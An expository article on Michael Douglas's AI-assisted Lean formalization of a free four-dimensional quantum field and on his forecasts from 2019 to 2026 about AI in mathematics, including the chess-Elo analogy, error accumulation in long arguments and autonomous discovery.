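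*Formalization of QFT* (2026) uses Lean to construct a quantum field and check its basic properties. Douglas wrote it with Sarah Hoback and Anna Mei of Harvard's physics laboratory and Ron Nissim, a mathematician at MIT. The field is the free massive bosonic field in four dimensions. It assigns one number to each point of space and time, and its ripples are particles with mass. "Free" means that the particles pass through one another unaffected. Mathematicians had known the theorem for decades, and the team followed a standard textbook by James Glimm and Arthur Jaffe. They wanted to see whether AI tools had made it practical to formalize an argument of this length.

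The construction treats time as a fourth direction of space. A quantum field then becomes a probability distribution over all possible configurations φ of the field. Physicists write the probability of a configuration as proportional to e^(−S), where

S = ½ ∫ ((∂φ)² + m²φ²) d⁴x

and m is the particle's mass, so large or rapidly varying configurations are unlikely. As a definition this fails. There is no uniform distribution over an infinite-dimensional space for the formula to modify, and a typical configuration is so rough that φ has no value at a single point. It does have a smeared-out value φ(f), weighted by a smooth function f. The team defined the distribution by requiring that for every such f

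average of e^(iφ(f)) = exp(−½ C(f, f))

The covariance C describes how strongly the field's values at different places are correlated. Minlos' theorem guarantees that exactly one distribution meets the requirement if the functions f form a "nuclear" space, a technical condition that stops probability from escaping to infinity.

They then proved in Lean that the distribution satisfies the five Glimm–Jaffe axioms, which in plain words require the following:

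- The average above varies analytically with f, which ensures that the correlations among any number of field values exist.
- It does not grow too fast as f gets larger.
- Shifting, rotating or reflecting the whole space changes nothing.
- If a quantity depends only on the field at positive times, its product with its mirror image at negative times has an average that is never negative. (The quantum theory would otherwise have negative probabilities.)
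- Averaging over a very long time gives the same answer as averaging over all configurations, which means that the theory has a single lowest-energy state.

Physicists have other lists of axioms, some closer to ordinary quantum mechanics. The team preferred this one because it turns the problem into a probability problem, and Mathlib, Lean's shared library, covers probability fairly well. Another known theorem recovers a quantum theory with real time from these axioms, but the team left it for later.

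### How the team wrote the proof

Douglas and Hoback began in July 2025 with an informal outline of the ideas, less detailed than a published proof. They asked two large language models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, to translate it into Lean. The results were poor, but useful as a list of the definitions and theorems they would need. So they wrote the basic definitions and the axioms themselves, and from then on relied mainly on coding agents, programs in which a language model writes code, runs it and revises it. The models improved throughout the project, and Douglas and colleagues thought the biggest improvement came with Anthropic's Claude Code that autumn.

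The team did much of the work backward from the goal. They asked an agent to prove one of the axioms. If it got stuck, they asked it for a "helper lemma", a simpler statement that would complete the proof if it were true. They accepted the lemma provisionally, finished the original proof and added the lemma to a list to prove later. Proving it might require more helper lemmas.

A helper lemma may be false, and any proof that relies on it is then worthless. The team tested some lemmas on numerical examples, but relied mainly on giving Claude's proposals to Gemini and GPT and passing their criticism back. Claude was usually the best at writing code, while Gemini was better at the underlying mathematics and physics. Later the team told the agents to propose lemmas that could appear in a textbook, without the project's own definitions. For example, a lemma should concern Euclidean space of any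 dimension, not the project's four-dimensional spacetime. This led to fewer false lemmas, and the true ones were easier to prove.

The most instructive mistake was in a definition written by the humans. They had defined the covariance as physicists do, by adding up waves of every wavenumber k, each weighted by 1/(k² + m²). In four dimensions the number of waves grows like k³, faster than the weights shrink. The absolute values of the terms therefore add up to infinity, and any finite answer depends on cancellations between positive and negative terms, and so on the order in which they are added. Physicists know how to handle this, but Mathlib assigns the value zero to an integral that does not converge absolutely. In Mathlib, the definition would therefore have described a field that is zero everywhere. Such a field satisfies all five axioms, so Lean could have accepted a correct proof that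 applied only to this trivial field.

Nissim noticed the problem soon after joining. The repair was to define the covariance between two points at distance r by the formula that the sum is supposed to produce,

C(r) = m K₁(mr) / (4π²r)

where K₁ is a standard function called a modified Bessel function. This grows only like 1/r² at short distances, which is harmless in four dimensions, and falls off exponentially at long ones. Its integrals against smooth functions therefore converge absolutely. The team then had the agents check other integrals in the same way.

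Other projects have had similar problems. For *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation*, Miller (2026) directed an AI system through a proof about large numbers of interacting particles. A faulty definition made a key statement vacuously true, and a human reader caught the error after Lean had accepted the code. In *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026) conclude more generally that AI is weaker at choosing definitions than at writing proofs, and that a checked proof does not show that its definitions describe the intended physics.

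### Assumptions and failures

The first release of the code assumed three known results: Minlos' theorem, the fact that the space of functions f is nuclear, and Goursat's theorem from complex analysis. The team had expected to assume the first, and gave up on proving the other two after seeing how much code they would take. Douglas later formalized proofs of the first two, and a revised argument avoided the third. Matteo Cipollina, a member of the Lean community, independently found another way to avoid the assumptions. The final theorem now depends only on Lean and its libraries.

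One ingredient was Bochner's theorem, the finite-dimensional counterpart of Minlos' theorem. In February 2026 Claude Code formalized it in two days with almost no help. Experienced people had needed about a week to formalize one page of a textbook.

Douglas and colleagues also described problems with the models, which were prone to false analogies. A model might apply a fact about ordinary matrices in a setting where it fails, even after being told how the proof should go. The best defense was to use each new definition to prove a small extra fact, which usually exposed any mistake. The agents also relied on comments in the code more than on the code itself, so out-of-date comments misled them, and their summaries focused on trivia and left out the main ideas. Sometimes an agent added lemmas for hours without making progress, until a person suggested a better approach.

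They expected some of these weaknesses to be short-lived, and the tools have improved quickly. In September 2026, according to Krippendorf and colleagues, Anthropic released a complete Lean formalization of the far longer proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

The result is modest as physics, since nobody doubted the theorem and a field whose particles never interact avoids the subject's main difficulty, constructing fields whose particles do. The project was a test of method, and it succeeded. Four people used general-purpose AI tools to formalize a substantial piece of mathematical physics in about nine months. Krippendorf and colleagues count it among the notable large AI-assisted formalizations, but warn that such code can be hard to read and often falls short of the standards of shared libraries.

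### Physics without proofs

The team's plans included the theorem that leads back to real time, which Douglas was studying with the physicist Xi Yin, and the simplest interacting fields, in two dimensions, on which Douglas had already made progress. Mathematicians have proved these results on paper, too, but most of theoretical physics relies on arguments that physicists trust and nobody can prove.

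The working paper *Axioms for physical reasoning* (Douglas, July 2026) applies Lean to a result in physics that has no full proof. In 1994, Nathan Seiberg and Edward Witten found the exact low-energy behavior of a supersymmetric relative of the theory of the strong force. A full proof would first require a rigorous construction of that theory, which is a large part of one of the Millennium Prize problems. Douglas instead wrote the physical assumptions as eight named hypotheses and used Lean to check what follows from them. In the simplest case, the hypotheses determine the Seiberg–Witten solution uniquely, apart from equivalent ways of describing it. The proof also uses five classical theorems that Douglas chose not to formalize.

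Most of the difficulty was again in stating things correctly. In the first version, Douglas treated the strength of the force as an ordinary function with one value at each point. Outside reviewers pointed out that such a function would have to be constant, which would make the theory free. Several hypotheses were so weak that anything would satisfy them. One set of proposed mathematical assumptions passed 62 numerical checks at 40-digit precision, but an AI model that was asked to look for faults then found three gaps in it. Lean cannot check whether the hypotheses are true of nature, but it forces a physicist to list them. Douglas argues that this is valuable when AI systems produce derivations with invented assumptions.

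Formalization might be wasted effort if AI systems become reliable without proof assistants. Douglas and his colleagues took this possibility seriously because AI systems had done well at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with both formal and ordinary proofs. They gave two reasons to expect formalization to last. The first is that the exact sciences have generally become more rigorous, with theoretical physics among the few exceptions. The second is an analogy with compiling a program, which means translating all the code in advance instead of line by line as it runs. Compiling takes more work at the start but is worthwhile for large programs that people use for years, and Douglas and his colleagues expect the same of formalizing large theories such as QFT.

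The comparison is reasonable, but it depends on people reusing the formal code. Douglas and colleagues themselves worried that separate groups would define the same objects in incompatible ways, and about 2,300 contributions to Mathlib were waiting for review when they wrote. If nobody builds on a formal proof, a reliable AI system could check the ordinary version again whenever someone asked.

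## Forecasts about AI and mathematics, 2019 to 2026

### The 2030 talk

In 2019, Douglas began forecasting what computers would do for mathematics, in the talk "How will we do mathematics in 2030?" He looked for research that met a clear need and was already making progress, and asked where it would be in ten years. Most of his answers were about tools for people who check proofs, look for results or teach.

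His longest example was search. Anyone who proves a theorem wants to know whether it is new, but a new idea has no name to type into an ordinary search engine. One could search for the formula instead. At MIT in February 2020, Douglas showed what happened when he tried this on SearchOnMath, a Brazilian website. He typed in a rough definition of a prime number p, as a number that nothing greater than 1 divides, and the top result was a question about how to represent primes. When he corrected the definition, since every prime divides itself, and wrote q in place of p, the site no longer recognized it. A German search engine that let a variable match any letter avoided this problem, but Douglas did not find it much better overall. Most concepts also depend on other concepts. To describe a simple group, for example, one first has to define a normal subgroup in notation the computer accepts.

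Douglas concluded that computers would need a systematic library of definitions. The mathematician Thomas Hales had begun one, which would hold formal statements of theorems without their proofs. Douglas estimated that it would contain about 50,000 definitions and fill 10,000 pages, and thought a hundred experts with some help could write it in a couple of years.

In September 2021, Douglas put the predictions in writing in a version of the talk for the physics laboratory CERN. He wrote that by 2030 a large database of formal mathematics would exist, with computers doing most of the translation. Mathematicians would routinely search by meaning, and at least one such search would turn up an unsuspected connection between two fields. AI would make proof assistants about as convenient as computer algebra programs, so that many people would use one perhaps once a month. New textbooks would make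 computation part of the subject. At MIT he had set a stricter test for these textbooks, which was that professors would have to prefer them to the ones they had written themselves.

He was more cautious about whether computers would prove major results on their own. He expected them to keep solving intricate problems by searching through huge numbers of cases. One example was dividing the whole numbers from 1 to n into two sets so that neither contains a solution of a² + b² = c². A computer had shown that this is possible for n up to 7,824 and impossible for n = 7,825, with a proof of about 200 terabytes.

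Some researchers at Google thought that machines would do far more than this by 2030. Douglas called it premature to expect computers to "solve math in 10 years". He argued that a single step of mathematical reasoning is no easier than a step of reasoning about anything else, and computers could not yet reliably answer general questions about plane tickets. But mathematicians chain tens of thousands of steps, while a lawyer who can see three steps ahead is doing well. If machines learned to reason reliably, mathematics would therefore be affected before most fields. Even then he expected a delay of about ten years, like the one between the 2006 advance in computer Go and AlphaGo.

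### Language models in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The following July, in the review *Large Language Models*, Douglas explained to mathematicians and physicists how such a system works. An LLM assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. The simplest way to estimate these probabilities is to count which words follow which in a large collection of text. This works for strings of three or four words, but the whole internet contains only about 10¹² words, and hardly any of the plausible strings of twenty. The transformer, the kind of network behind modern LLMs, instead turns each word into a list of numbers and learns how the words in a passage relate to one another. Training adjusts its parameters to reduce

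L = −(1/N) Σ log P(next word | preceding words)

where the sum runs over the N words of the training text. If the model gave every correct word a probability of 1/20, e^L would be 20, as if it were choosing among twenty equally likely words. The best models of 2023 did about that well.

Researchers had found that L falls as a small power of a model's size, the amount of text and the computing power. The exponents in the review are between 0.076 and 0.095, so a tenfold increase in one of these factors lowers L by 16 to 20 percent, provided the others are not limiting. Douglas compared this with particle accelerators. Physicists can calculate the energy a larger machine will reach, but not whether it will find new particles. Similarly, nobody had a strong reason to expect that lowering L would produce a model that could write computer code, but it did.

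According to the review, the main weaknesses of the models of the time were that they had no long-term memory, planned badly, invented facts and reasoned unreliably. Google's Minerva could solve problems such as finding m + n when the first n whole numbers have variance 10 and the first m even numbers have variance 16. It set (n² − 1)/12 = 10 and (m² − 1)/3 = 16, found n = 11 and m = 7, and answered 18. But Minerva and GPT-4 each got only about half of such problems right, though GPT-4 answered about 90 percent of simpler questions correctly. Douglas left open whether these weaknesses would have simple technical solutions or prove to be more serious barriers.

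AI models soon improved at mathematics. According to the Harvard Gazette's *AI leaps from math dunce to whiz*, published in July 2025, the applied mathematician Michael Brenner tried AI models on a graduate course in fall 2023, when they solved 30 to 50 percent of the problems from the first three weeks. In spring 2025, AI models solved the hardest problems in the course.

### The chess analogy

In March 2025 Douglas told a Harvard audience that AI had so far affected pure mathematics and theoretical physics only mildly. He expected this to change and used computer chess to estimate how fast.

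The difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts the result of a game between them. Chess programs gained about 54 points a year. In 1992 they could compete with masters rated 2200, and by 2004 programs on small computers reliably beat players rated 2800, the level of the world's best. In 2015 more than 5,000 active players were rated between 2200 and 2299, and four were rated 2800 or above.

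To compare this with AI in general, Douglas used an index he had built with Sergiy Verstyuk, also at CMSA. Their index, described in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025), combines 8,858 benchmarks, each a task paired with a data set, much as a stock market index combines share prices. It rises when a system beats the record on a benchmark or when researchers introduce a new benchmark, and it doubles about every two and a half to three years.

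In the talk Douglas put this at a factor of ten in about eight years and matched a factor of ten to 400 Elo points, which chess programs gained in a little over seven. The two slopes were therefore roughly the same. His slides equate a 400-point advantage with winning 95 percent of the time. The standard formula for a player's expected score with an advantage of d points,

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

gives 91 percent, and 95 percent would take about 512 points. The slip does not affect the comparison, because under the standard formula 400 points means odds of exactly ten to one.

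Douglas thought good AI assistants for mathematicians were very possible by 2026 or 2027. If AI then improved at the rate chess programs had, he predicted, it would have strong research abilities five years later, in 2031 or 2032, and would match the greatest mathematicians in history five years after that. "This is hard to believe, but there it is," he wrote. He listed a real understanding of the string landscape among the things such systems might make possible.

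The analogy has two weaknesses. Unlike an Elo rating, which measures how well a program plays chess, the index does not measure how well a system does research. Its benchmarks include Atari games, image generation and translation, and it goes up when somebody invents a new test. Also, even if the index and Elo ratings rise at the same rate, that does not show what level AI started from. Douglas suggested, with a question mark, that a candidate master at chess, rated about 2200, might correspond to a PhD student. If the gap between a PhD student and the greatest mathematicians is not 600 points, the dates are wrong.

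There was also a reason to doubt that the slope would stay the same, and it comes from Douglas and Verstyuk's own model. They described research output Y with a standard formula from economics, the Cobb–Douglas production function (named after a different Douglas, the economist Paul Douglas):

Y = A K^0.2 L^0.8

K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of researchers and A is their productivity. The exponents reflect that about 80 percent of the value American research organizations produce goes to staff pay. Doubling computing power alone raises output by only 15 percent. If computing power doubles every two years, it doubles output every ten, which matches the long-run growth in AI papers and patents. The benchmarks improved faster, perhaps because AI was taking a growing share of the world's computing.

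Douglas and Verstyuk concluded that the importance of human researchers was underappreciated. But if AI systems can do the researchers' work, L grows along with K, and output in this formula doubles every two years instead of every ten. Chess programs never helped write better chess programs this way. The two end the paper by raising the effect of AI on AI research as a question for later.

### Errors in long arguments

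Douglas also gave a reason why LLMs were not yet good assistants. A system that makes a mistake in a fraction ε of its steps can work without help for only about 1/ε steps. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting n steps right in a row is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls to about 37 percent at n = 1/ε. A system that is right on 90 percent of its steps can therefore manage about ten steps. To complete an argument of ten thousand steps, it would need an error rate of about one in ten thousand.

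This limit applies only if nothing catches the mistakes. With a proof assistant, a mistake requires another attempt but does not spoil the whole proof. In July 2025 Douglas told the Harvard Gazette that people were starting to have language models write proofs in a form a computer could check. His own quantum field theory project began the same month. With a checker, the possible length of a proof depends less on the error rate and more on how many attempts are possible, although a checker does not verify that the definitions are right.

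### Autonomous mathematical discovery

"Computers have discovered no new mathematics by themselves," Douglas wrote in the March 2025 slides. People had supplied every statement worth proving and had used computers only as tools, as in the discovery of the waves in the data on elliptic curves. He asked whether a computer given only the mathematics of 1800 could come up with group theory, or whether one given only the whole numbers could define fractions and realize that it had discovered something.

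He called the missing ability autonomous mathematical discovery. A system with this ability would find interesting new mathematics unaided and keep building on its own finds indefinitely. He found it hard to believe that a computer without some ability of this kind would prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He invited the audience to substitute any other famous problem.

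True statements are easy to produce but hard to choose among. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, give a deliberately silly example in which every pair from a few true statements is joined with "and", and the same is then done with the results. Each round roughly squares the number of statements, so five rounds turn ten statements into about 10³² that aren't worth reading.

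One way to choose is to ask what a new idea saves. In the 2021 talk Douglas had suggested that a statement is interesting if it makes many proofs simpler. The 2026 essay takes up a formula for this from earlier work on computer programs:

value of a definition = length of the library before − length of the definition − length of the library rewritten with it

If the same 50-line argument appears 20 times, it takes up 1,000 lines. Stating it once and referring to it in a single line each time takes 70, so the definition saves 930 lines.

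Short proofs matter because the time needed to find a proof grows exponentially with its length. Doubling the computing power therefore adds only a fixed amount to the length of proof that a search can reach. New concepts can help much more by shortening proofs. For example, writing a million by repeatedly adding 1 takes a million symbols, while writing it in decimal notation takes seven digits. This gives some support to Douglas's doubt about the Riemann hypothesis, because a machine has to invent better concepts if the shortest proof in existing terms is out of reach.

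Barkeshli and colleagues list ten criteria for a system that discovers mathematics. Among other things, it should propose new definitions as well as theorems, recognize which results are new, select a few as discoveries and explain why. The last criterion, which they call the "acid test", is that it should keep making discoveries for as long as it runs. They wrote in April 2026 that, as far as they knew, no system had passed this test. They had three language models grade five existing discovery systems, and none of the five met all ten criteria.

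They also described a paradox. Many people expected AI to match the best mathematicians within a decade, yet there was no generally accepted case of an AI making a discovery on its own, apart from computer searches in narrow domains. They thought this could not last, because if the optimists were right, AI systems would have to start making discoveries soon.

### The events of 2026

Five months later OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic.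 OpenAI denies having seen that work. In March 2025 Douglas had listed an earlier search for solutions with infinite speeds, by Buckmaster and Javier Gómez-Serrano, among the noteworthy uses of machine learning in mathematics.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder, a writer on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. Counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

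Douglas expected major results later than they came. In 2020 he thought ten years was too soon to expect them, but they took between six and seven. In 2025 he expected strong research abilities in 2031 or 2032, and they arrived about five years before that. His forecast of good assistants by 2026 or 2027 was right. The ten-year delay is also fairly accurate if counted from the invention of the transformer in 2017, but Douglas had not identified the transformer as the breakthrough. In 2020 he mentioned that a transformer might someday translate research papers into formal mathematics, and called the idea "pretty futuristic".

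Most of his forecasts about tools came true early, though often not in the way he predicted. Proof assistants became more useful because AI agents learned to write Lean, which remained hard for people to learn. Mathlib had about 1.7 million lines of code by March 2025, and the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Douglas then listed as in progress, was complete by September 2026. LLMs made the formal library less necessary for search because they can work from ordinary papers. The clearest early change in teaching was in coursework. Brenner replaced traditional homework with an assignment to invent problems that a good AI model could not solve, and the students produced nearly 700.

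Whether AI has also passed Douglas's test of discovery depends on which version one uses. The 2026 essay describes a "final test" that mathematicians already apply to each other. To pass, AI must either solve an open problem, such as a famous conjecture, or find a concept that helps to solve one or opens up new directions. The Navier–Stokes proof meets the first condition. It does not meet the 2025 standard, which excludes problems posed by people, and djbinder's count cannot show whether AI has met that standard, since a problem must be well known before it can appear in the ranking.

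The Navier–Stokes proof counts against Douglas's argument that a machine would need to make its own discoveries before it could solve a famous problem. The agents may have formed new concepts while looking for the proof, which would mean they had some of the ability he thought was missing. Or the proof may have needed no new concepts, which would mean the ability matters less for solving problems than he supposed. In either case, a system can solve a problem of this kind without first showing that it can choose its own problems.

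### Remarks on risk

Douglas's published remarks on the dangers of AI are brief. In the 2023 review, Douglas thought it reasonable that the new systems had revived old hopes and fears about AI, and called it urgent to forecast what AI could do and decide wisely how to use it. Douglas ends the March 2025 slides by expecting "great opportunities and great dangers", without elaborating. Douglas and Verstyuk mention jobs lost to AI and suggest that demand for skilled researchers would create some new ones.

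The 2026 essay is more specific about a smaller worry, that people who leave the details to AI may understand less, just as people who rely on GPS may lose their sense of direction. Barkeshli and colleagues still expect people to go on doing mathematics, because the number of possible directions grows too quickly for any collection of machines to explore them all.
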